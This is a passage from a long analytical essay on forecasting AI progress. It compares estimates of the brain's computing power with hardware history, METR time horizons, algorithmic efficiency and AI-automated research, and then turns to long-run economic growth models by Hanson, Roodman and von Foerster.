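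Kurzweil's early estimate of human-level computing power, in Edge's *The Singularity*, was 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He described a hundred trillion connections working at once, which implies 200 calculations per second for each. By 2005 he had rounded the total down to 10^16, which he expected $1,000 to buy by around 2020, according to Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005). His 2024 book uses 10^14, according to a blogger's review, *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024). In an interview with Science Friday, he mentioned only "about a trillion", or 10^12, though he may have misspoken.

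In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil still expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity around 2045. Cutting the estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold should bring forward the date when hardware matches it by six or seven doublings, so the later dates must depend on something else.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for a much longer study, commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared four methods:

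- **Mechanistic:** work out how much computing it takes to model the brain's signals in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Bostrom's count is of this type. Carlsmith found results between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second plausible.
- **Functional:** find a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scale up, as Moravec did. Carlsmith gave this less weight, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain.
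- **Limit:** use physics to set a ceiling. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If one FLOP can do the work of at least one erasure, that many FLOP per second would be enough.
- **Communication:** infer computing capacity from how fast the brain moves information around. Carlsmith discussed this only briefly.

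Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. None of the methods gives a minimum, because a machine might do the same tasks more efficiently. He also warned that neuroscience is a shaky basis for these estimates. Researchers have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but they still can't simulate the worm's behaviour across a wide range of conditions.

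| Estimate | Basis | FLOP per second | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | Before 2030, in a home computer |
| Bostrom, 1998, lower | Moravec's figure | 10^14 | 2004–2008, in the best supercomputer |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper | Signals at synapses | 10^17 | 2015–2024, in the best supercomputer |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Connections between neurons | 2 × 10^16 | About 2020, for $1,000 |
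| Kurzweil, 2005 | All regions of the brain | 10^16 | About 2020, for $1,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Revised figure | 10^14 | 2029, for human-level AI |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Four methods compared | 10^13 to 10^17; best guess 10^15 | None |

An instruction, a calculation and a FLOP are different things, but the table treats them as the same. The resulting error is probably small compared with the other errors.

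### How much does the date depend on the estimate?

A thousandfold error in the brain estimate moves the projected date of human-level computing power by about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. At 18 months per doubling, that is 15 years. Kurzweil once estimated the difference at only nine years, because he expected faster doubling. The most pessimistic guess at the 1992 workshop was a ten-billionfold shortfall, which would take 33 doublings, or about 50 years, to close.

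The price of the machine matters just as much. Moravec and Bostrom both used 10^14, but Moravec's date is about two decades later than Bostrom's. Bostrom asked when the world's best supercomputer would reach that speed, and added up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to one. Moravec asked when a $1,000 computer would reach it. One supercomputer that Bostrom mentions cost $94 million, and its price would have to halve between 16 and 17 times to reach $1,000.

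Moravec's reason for waiting was that he saw no point in tying up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available cheaply. David Villa, another commentator, objected that if $20 million bought something close to human intelligence, $30 or $40 million might buy something beyond it, which could then help make its successors cheap. Moravec answered that the real cost would be hundreds of millions, and that nobody with that kind of money expected AI to repay it. Villa's objection is strong if human-level hardware matters because machines will start to improve machines, since one expensive machine might be enough to begin that process. But if the hardware matters because machines will replace workers, the machines must first become cheaper than workers.

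The doubling time is uncertain too. Grace (2015) notes that by 2009 Moravec expected to wait another 20 or 30 years, apparently because he thought computers were no longer getting cheaper as quickly.

Steady doubling therefore makes the forecast fairly robust, but it also makes the threshold less precise. Hardware that doubles every 18 months takes 15 years to get from 10^14 to 10^17, so if growth doesn't speed up at the lower figure, one can still reasonably expect it to at the upper one. Reaching Carlsmith's 10^21 would take another 20 years. An estimate this loose might support a forecast of faster growth at some point within a generation, but not of a sudden change at a particular time.

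### One brain or all brains?

These forecasts compare one machine with one brain. Finney (1998) suggested comparing the world's total computing power with its total brainpower. He expected computers to make up most of the combined power within a few decades if computing power kept growing with both Moore's law and the economy. If programs also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor.

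The two critical values, one machine matching one brain and all machines together matching all human brains, can be decades apart. If there is only one machine and it equals one brain, its speed has to double about 33 times to match eight billion brains, which takes roughly 50 years at 18 months per doubling. With a million such machines, each has to match only 8,000 brains, which takes 13 doublings, or about 20 years. With a billion machines, it takes three doublings, or four and a half years. These figures assume that the number of machines stays fixed. The first supercomputer equal to a brain would therefore barely change the world's total computing power, whereas a $1,000 computer equal to a brain could change it within a few years, because people buy such computers in enormous numbers.

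Yudkowsky did not address this difference in the essay that contains his halving series. He expected computers to reach human equivalence around 2035 and the amount of intelligence on the planet to take "a huge jump" at that point. That jump would require billions of such computers to exist already.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from comparing total machine and human computing power. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, multiplies 10^16 calculations per second for each brain by ten billion brains to get 10^26 for the human race. The research group AI Impacts pieced together the rest in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second, and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then match all living human brains in computing power.

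Kurzweil put the singularity in the mid-2040s, when the computing power produced in a year would be a billion times that of all human brains. AI Impacts could not see why a profound disruption should happen then and not in the early 2030s, when computing power would reach the human level. Kurzweil's reason was that the earlier expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough, but this doesn't explain why a factor of a billion would suffice.

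Sullivan thought it was misleading to compare the total power of computers with that of human brains, because most human intelligence goes into seeing, hearing, talking and office politics, and very little into designing computers. He wanted to compare the thought an Intel engineer can give to a chip design with the power of the chips the engineer uses. On that measure, computers could account for most of the thinking in their own industry long before they matched eight billion brains.

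### Hardware, software or knowledge?

Vinge expected the software for self-aware machines to take many false starts, so that the machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. In September 1998, he judged the second most likely outcome to be no singularity, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large programs. A delay in software could make the change more abrupt, since the software would then trigger the jump and the hardware would determine only its size. If the right program came 15 years after the hardware, the first machine as capable as a person might think a thousand times faster.

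Bostrom and Kurzweil both hoped to get the software by studying the brain. Bostrom pointed to evidence that the cortex starts out as a fairly general learning device. In one experiment, researchers rerouted visual signals to the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, and that region came to respond to visual features. Programmers might therefore need only a few learning rules and a rough initial structure, which Bostrom thought neuroscience could supply by about 2012. He called this "a wild guess", and in 2008 he added that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent.

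Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", but argued that the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year. Doubling the data about the brain doesn't necessarily double our understanding of it. AI Impacts also objected that Kurzweil had not compared software progress with hardware progress or measured software progress in years.

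Yudkowsky was more confident, claiming in 1998 that he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years if he had hardware equal to a brain and a project the size of the Manhattan Project. With substantially less hardware, he thought it would probably take ten. If he was right, there was no sharp hardware threshold, because having much less than a brain's worth would only double the time. AI Impacts similarly allows for human-level AI when either hardware or software is below human level, if the other is good enough to compensate.

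Hanson objected that growth had sped up for a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and better software does not answer this objection. Finney replied that many things affect progress and that powerful computers could make a difference. Hanson accepted that they would make some difference, but saw no reason to think it would be enough to produce the very rapid growth Vinge described. His objection has less force against Finney's own measure, because the number of brains, and so total brainpower, grew enormously over the same period.

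Finney also worried that new ideas might leave the laboratory faster than society could absorb them. Hanson answered that this had long been normal, since there had always been more ideas than people could carry out. If so, the limit is how fast people can put ideas to use, and faster thinking would mainly add to the backlog.

In his comments on Moravec's article, Hanson proposed knowledge as another candidate. Moravec's examples of progress that kept pace with hardware were chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to need so much computing, and had chosen problems where they thought the main obstacle was their programs' lack of knowledge. Cyc, the best-known attempt to overcome that obstacle, had employed people for over a decade to enter everyday facts and rules of thumb by hand. If those researchers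 were right, Moravec had drawn his evidence from the fields most likely to support him. Włodzisław Duch, another commentator, recalled that the "fifth generation" AI project had stressed how many logical inferences its machines would make per second, and that little had come of it.

Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a giant mistake in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most intuition is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether faster computers would help people gather that knowledge any faster. Moravec didn't answer directly. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power, but maintained that under current circumstances computing power was "the pacing factor for AI".

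Moravec then illustrated this with a simple model. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would achieve full AI in year 20, when their machines matched the brain's computing power. If their employers fired seven-eighths of them and spent the savings on hardware, the remaining 125 would have enough power in year 17. Ten researchers with supercomputers would have it in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. His doubt made trial and error a second input alongside computing power, so the model resembled the bakery that needs both ovens and flour.

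Hanson said that completing the model would require specifying how the rate of successful trials depended on computing power and the number of researchers. He pointed out that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

By 2020 machine learning had partly merged the three candidates. Training, as Carlsmith puts it, turns computing power and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to make. For example, the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from about five million games against itself. Training makes hardware more important than Vinge's warning suggests, but it also raises the critical value. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition system that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.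 A computer as fast as a brain might be able to run a human-level program but be far too slow to train one in a reasonable time.

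## What happened when computers reached the estimated power of a brain?

Supercomputers passed 10^14 FLOP per second, Moravec's estimate for the brain, in 2005. They passed 10^17, Bostrom's upper estimate, in 2018. Bostrom had expected these crossings in 2004–2008 and 2015–2024, so he was right about the hardware. But no machine on either date could do most of what a person can. The supercomputers' owners mainly used them to simulate things like nuclear weapons and the climate.

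Single chips took about 12 to 14 years longer to reach the same speeds.

| FLOP per second | Whose estimate | First supercomputer | First single AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec; Bostrom, lower; Kurzweil, 2024 | 2005, Blue Gene/L | 2017, Nvidia V100 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, best guess | 2008, Roadrunner | 2022, Nvidia H100 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 | 2011, K computer | 2025, Nvidia B300, with 4-bit numbers only |
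| 10^17 | Bostrom, upper | 2018, Summit | None yet |

The supercomputer dates come from the Top500 list, which measures how fast each machine solves a large set of equations using 64-bit numbers. The chip dates use Nvidia's own ratings for 16-bit numbers, except for the B300. Shorter numbers are less exact but much faster to work with, and neural networks tolerate them well. The chip dates are therefore a little too early for a strict comparison with the supercomputer dates.

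Forecasts of price were less accurate than forecasts of speed. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2020, but a $700 Nvidia graphics card that year performed about 10^14 with 16-bit numbers, a hundredth as many. Moravec expected a home computer to reach 10^14 before 2030, and this happened about ten years early.

The world's AI chips don't yet match the estimated computing power of all human brains. The research group Epoch AI, which counts chip sales, put the total stock above 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP per second. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second per brain, that equals 15 million brains, and matching all eight billion would take about 530 times as much. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate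 it would match all human brains in 2031. But growth may be slowing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the stock can't grow faster than sales for long. At 2.5-fold a year, the date would be late 2032. With these two growth rates, Moravec's estimate of the brain gives a date of about 2029 or 2030, and Bostrom's upper estimate gives one between 2035 and 2037. Kurzweil's date for all brains together, the early 2030s, still looks reasonable, even though he was badly wrong about the price of computing power equal to one brain.

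### When did AI reach human level on defined work?

Some milestones in AI came before computers reached the estimates of a brain's power, and some came after. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, eight years before any computer reached Moravec's figure. In 2015, programs overtook people on a standard test of labelling photographs, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Each of these systems could do only one kind of task.

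METR's time horizon covers a wider range of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR fits a curve to the results to find the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. An agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person, so the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

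| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Best public models | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and are quite uncertain. For Opus 4.5, the plausible range is from under 3 hours to about 12. The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added harder tasks because the old set had too few long ones to test the newest models. It finds that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

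AI could therefore do software tasks that take a skilled person an hour about 17 years after the first supercomputer passed Carlsmith's best guess of the brain's computing power, but only three years after a single chip did. This supports Moravec's side of his disagreement with Bostrom about price. The first machine to reach the brain's estimated speed was very expensive and changed little. AI progressed on general work once thousands of chips that fast were affordable, although we can't tell from one case whether the chips determined the timing.

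How far the time horizon measures human-level work is open to dispute. METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to score, and the people it times, like new hires, lack an experienced employee's background. Models do worse when the work needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful, though the newest models came much closer to an acceptable standard than those of a year earlier. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work and that no model met the standard it expects of an employee.

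Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is a strong reason not to take a horizon of "27 hours" to mean 27 hours of any job. It matters less for a threshold account, which depends on whether growth changed, and METR's growth rate is more robust than its horizon lengths. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent.

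Doubling an AI's time horizon is harder at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the apparent gain between GPT-4 and early 2025 therefore required little improvement in ability, and the doublings since then have reflected larger improvements.

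### Running a mind and training one

A brain's speed is at best a guide to the computing power needed to run a human-level program, and the estimates now look high even for that. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the design of its model Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025. METR put the model's time horizon at just under an hour. The model uses 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token, or piece of a word, and each parameter takes about 2 FLOP. Writing 20 tokens a second, faster than anyone talks, therefore takes roughly 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP per second, several hundred times less than Carlsmith's best guess for a brain. The model can't do everything a brain does, such as see and walk, but it didn't need a brain's estimated speed for the kind of work METR tested.

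Training takes far more computation. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP per second, it does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years. A single H100 runs at about the same speed, so it would also need about 32 years. Ten thousand of them running at full speed could do it in little more than a day.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast on the cost of training. *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (Cotra, 2020) asks when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The method has three steps:

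1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, using facts about biology as anchors.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce that amount. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three years or so.
3. Estimate how much computation the best-funded project could buy each year, given the price of chips and people's willingness to spend. Transformative AI becomes affordable when this amount reaches the amount required.

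Cotra used six anchors, ranging from the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing to about 10^41 FLOP for all the computing that nervous systems have done since they first evolved. She gave most weight to three in between. These assumed a neural network that needs about ten times as much computation to run as a brain, and used measurements of existing networks to estimate how much training it would need. If the network could learn from feedback every second, training would take several times 10^30 FLOP. If feedback took a thousand times as long to arrive, training would take a thousand times as much computation. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, gives the resulting forecast as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

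Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the whole approach is hopeless. He writes it as an imaginary conversation that begins with Moravec's 1988 forecast of strong AI in about 2010. His main objection is that machines and brains use resources differently, so the amount a brain uses is no guide to how much a machine will need. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. In the conversation, Open Philanthropy answers that Moravec made an obvious mistake by ignoring the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky replies that the mistake looks obvious only to people who grew up with deep learning. He means that a new way of building AI could make Cotra's calculations look just as naive.

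In 2022, Cotra brought her own median estimate forward to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander judged that most of the report's assumptions had held up better than its challengers' and that it had anticipated the AI boom. But he thought its forecast of a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible.

Some arithmetic suggests how both halves of that verdict can be right. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026 with 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms had improved at Cotra's assumed rate, matching that model with 2020 methods would take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, far below her three middle anchors. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year, it would take 7 × 10^28. At six times a year, it would take nearly 5 × 10^30, close to the lowest of the three. Cotra may therefore have been roughly right about how much computation the task would require with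 2020 methods, but wrong about how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount. That partly supports Yudkowsky, who had expected AI sooner than she did and thought methods mattered more than hardware. But the arithmetic doesn't support his stronger claim that the anchors carry no information.

Her lowest anchor was the computation of a human upbringing, and training a model with that much computation was not enough to match an educated adult at most work. Google trained its language model PaLM in 2022 with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice that amount, and PaLM still fell far short.

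### Computing power or better algorithms?

The estimate of six times a year comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put the results of many tests on a single scale of ability, compared models that reached the same level in different years, and found that the training computation needed fell about sixfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the long run. By these estimates, algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware and spending.

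Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes an even larger share to algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold above which President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report training runs to the government. Kaplan adds that outsiders have typically overestimated the amount of computation used in training. If so, they have also credited hardware with gains that came from algorithms.

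This is hard to reconcile with the idea that computing power is the only thing holding AI back, but there are good reasons not to dismiss it.

Many algorithms help only at a large scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, the main innovations accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older networks grows as training gets bigger. A transformer invented in 1998 would have been of little use. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that such algorithms weaken the case for AI improving itself without more hardware. He thinks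 the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the scale of training doesn't change much in that time.

Another reason is that researchers need computers to find better algorithms. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research that year, and that only a minority of it went on the final training runs of released models. The final run can therefore be a small part of what a model costs to develop. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

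In the bakery example, hiring more bakers adds nothing if ovens are the limit. AI companies offer a similar test, because they have recently added a great deal of labour, in the form of AI systems that do research, while their supply of chips has grown no faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one such company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

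Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this rules out the strictest view, on which faster labour is useless without faster growth in computing. A later shortage of chips remains possible, and he had always found that more plausible. Some of the speed-up may also have come from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which made progress easier for a while. Readers can't check much of the evidence, since METR says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Still, this is the nearest thing to a direct test, and extra labour did raise output over this period. Computing power and research labour seem able to partly replace each other.

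### Chislenko's objection

Chislenko would have been suspicious of the search for a single variable. He had watched enthusiasts move from population to energy to spaceflight to computing. He thought people pick whatever is about to peak because it is the hottest trend of the moment, and then forget that they were just as excited about something else the day before. He once calculated with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Chislenko said that projecting a trend without a mechanism is just a mental exercise.

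Chislenko's warning has been a poor forecast about computing. He imagined computers becoming a million times faster in forty years. The fastest supercomputer of mid-1998 ran at 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP per second and the fastest of 2022 at 1.1 × 10^18, a nearly millionfold gain in 24 years. The clock speed of ordinary processors did stop rising on his schedule, in about 2005, but engineers got further gains by running many processors side by side. His other examples have also had mixed results. Rocket launches to orbit fell for decades after the space race, then passed their old record in the early 2020s. He said progress in weather forecasting had stopped, but forecasts have kept improving by roughly a day per decade, so a five-day forecast is now about as good as a four-day forecast was ten years ago.

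He was closer to right about mechanisms. His remark about very fast insects describes the years from 2005 to 2018 fairly well. He said that going further would take better design methods, which would have to come from either slow humans or automatic evolution. Training turned out to be an automatic method that needs enormous amounts of computing, so the hardware he thought insufficient became the means of getting the missing designs.

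Attention has moved on again, though computing power hasn't peaked. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies set common limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is a more informative measure of a model than the computation that went into it, but it doesn't capture anything the model learns from reinforcement learning. Anyone who proposes a critical value of loss will have to explain why growth should change at that value, as Moravec did for computing power.

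### What kind of threshold was it?

Today's AI systems required plentiful computing power. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The supercomputer Roadrunner, which reached Carlsmith's figure for a brain in 2008, would have needed more than 600 years to do that much computation. Even with algorithms a hundred times as efficient, the training would have occupied the whole machine for six years. The speed of one brain has no special significance here, since many slower machines or fewer faster ones could have done the same computation.

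Brain-level speed was not sufficient, and no single date marks the crossing. Supercomputers took 13 years to get from Moravec's estimate to Bostrom's upper one, which single chips have not yet reached. The clearest change in pace does not clearly match any of the crossings. METR found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but about every four months from 2023 onwards. Chips had passed 10^14 six years before that change and reached 10^15 only months before it, so a supporter of Carlsmith's estimate could claim a match. But that estimate was so loose that it could have matched a change at almost any time in those twenty years.

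The share of AI research that machines do is a better candidate for the critical variable, because it would change the exponent in Ord's model. It can also be measured, though only roughly. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the line that its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration", which refers to the speed of progress rather than the speed of computers.

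## Were farming and industry sudden jumps or parts of one acceleration?

People who expect AI to change the growth rate often point out that it has changed before, with farming and again with industry. If those changes were sudden jumps, something must have set them off, and it makes sense to look for a limiting variable and a critical value. But growth may instead have sped up smoothly for ten thousand years, in which case the two revolutions are parts of a single curve that historians singled out and named. Deciding between these readings requires figures for world output over thousands of years, which nobody recorded at the time.

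### How do economists estimate output before 1800?

Estimates of world output over the long run start from population. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so the size of the world economy was roughly the number of people times the cost of keeping one alive. David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, built one series of estimates in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). For 10,000 BC, he multiplied 4 million people by $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, and got a world output of $1.6 billion. The figure for 2019 is $73.6 trillion.

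The population figures come from a few ancient censuses and from estimates of how many people a given kind of farming could feed. Many go back to an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) quotes their assurance that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Different authors' totals rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but they copied and adjusted one another's figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. One database puts the possible error at 25 per cent either way for 1700, 75 per cent for AD 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC.

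Estimating income per person adds more guesswork. In 1998 the economist Brad DeLong produced the first output series to cover a million years. He had noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, faster population growth went with higher incomes, so he used ancient population growth to infer ancient incomes. Roodman doubts that a pattern from the period when incomes were rising above subsistence applies to periods when they were not. Estimates by the historian Angus Maddison show incomes falling slightly between AD 1 and 1000 and then rising substantially by 1500, while DeLong's method gives a large rise in the first period and a small one in the second.

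Roodman fills the gaps between Maddison's figures by assuming that incomes rose and fell with population. As a result, world income per person falls after the Black Death in his series, although historians think the survivors in Europe became richer.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson took DeLong's series for world output, replaced the oldest figures, and asked whether a few exponential curves could reproduce it. He describes history as a sequence of growth modes, periods in which world output grows at a roughly steady exponential rate. A new mode starts as a tiny sector inside the old economy and keeps growing at its own rate until it makes up most of the economy.

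The simplest version of the model adds the modes together. A more flexible version combines them with this formula:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the outputs of two modes. With a = 1 they simply add up. With a larger a, the modes act as substitutes and the economy switches sharply from one to the other. With a below 1, they complement each other and the change is gradual. Hanson's best fits were:

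| Mode | Doubling time (simple sum) | Largest from | Doubling time (flexible formula) | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | not needed | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The unnamed mode doesn't correspond to anything in particular. Hanson thought it appeared only because a simple sum can't produce a slow enough change from farming to industry, so he tried the flexible formula. That gave a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which is plausible because farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour. It gave a = 0.094 for the arrival of industry, which is also plausible because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial techniques then improved farming.

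In Hanson's preferred fit, the transition to industry is very slow for a jump. Industry became the larger part of the world economy only in 2020, the last date in the table, some 250 years after the first cotton mills. The growth rate in this formula is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and with Hanson's estimates the weight on industry takes about 430 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent.

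Ege Erdil, a forecaster who favours the idea of distinct phases, attributed the late date to geography. Industry reached Britain and the Netherlands first, then the rest of Europe, then Japan, and the world total blends these changes into one long transition. This must be part of the answer, but Britain's own growth was also gradual. Its output grew by about 0.6 per cent a year between 1476 and 1781, and by 2 per cent a year from then until the early 1900s, according to one set of estimates. Even at 0.6 per cent, output doubles in about 115 years, far faster than in the farming mode. After seeing these figures, Erdil agreed that the picture was less clear than he had thought.

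The estimated date also depends on which years the data cover. When Hanson refitted the flexible formula using only figures up to 1900, it put industry's takeover in 2060 and predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, compared with 37-fold in his data. The simple sum came much closer, predicting 35-fold.

The foraging mode has the weakest support. Hanson had only two population figures from before 10,000 BC: about ten thousand people two million years ago, and about half a million in 750,000 BC. Growing from ten thousand people to four million over two million years takes between eight and nine doublings, so the average doubling time is nearly a quarter of a million years whatever happened in between. Roodman also recalculated the half-million figure from the land area and population density in its source and got 9.65 million. The source's author readily agreed there was probably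 a mistake.

### Does Hanson's extrapolation work?

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson rounded the doubling times to 250,000 years before farming, 900 years under farming and 15 years under industry. Farming had therefore sped growth up about 250 times and industry about 60 times. He wrote that after another transition of the same kind, the world economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

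Dividing fifteen years by 250 and by 60 gives a longer range, from about three weeks to three months. Applying the same speed-ups to 6.3 years, the industrial doubling time in the flexible formula, gives nine days to five and a half weeks, so the article may have mixed the two models.

This slip matters less than the choice of model. In the simple sum, the unnamed mode counts as a transition too, and the speed-ups around it were only about 15-fold and 4-fold. If the next speed-up matches a past one, the next doubling time would be about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The flexible formula gives 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, close to the two weeks that Bostrom mentions in *Superintelligence*. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". But the estimate is based on three speed-ups, one of which compares two different things, the growth of animal brains and the growth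 of the human population.

Hanson's dates for the next transition are even less certain. Output doubled about nine times under foraging and seven times under farming, and by 2008 it had doubled ten times under industry. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next transition is overdue. Animal brains doubled in size 16 times before people appeared, and using that number instead puts the next transition at around 2075. Hanson admitted he knew of no reason why the number of doublings should be similar.

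### One curve instead of three

Hanson also fitted a hyperbola to his data. It reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for the growth modes. That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because both of his mode models have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. Other researchers have made a better case for a single curve.

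In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. The curve reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, and each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. It rises from three billion people in 1960 to six billion by about 1993, twelve billion by 2010 and twenty-four billion by 2018.

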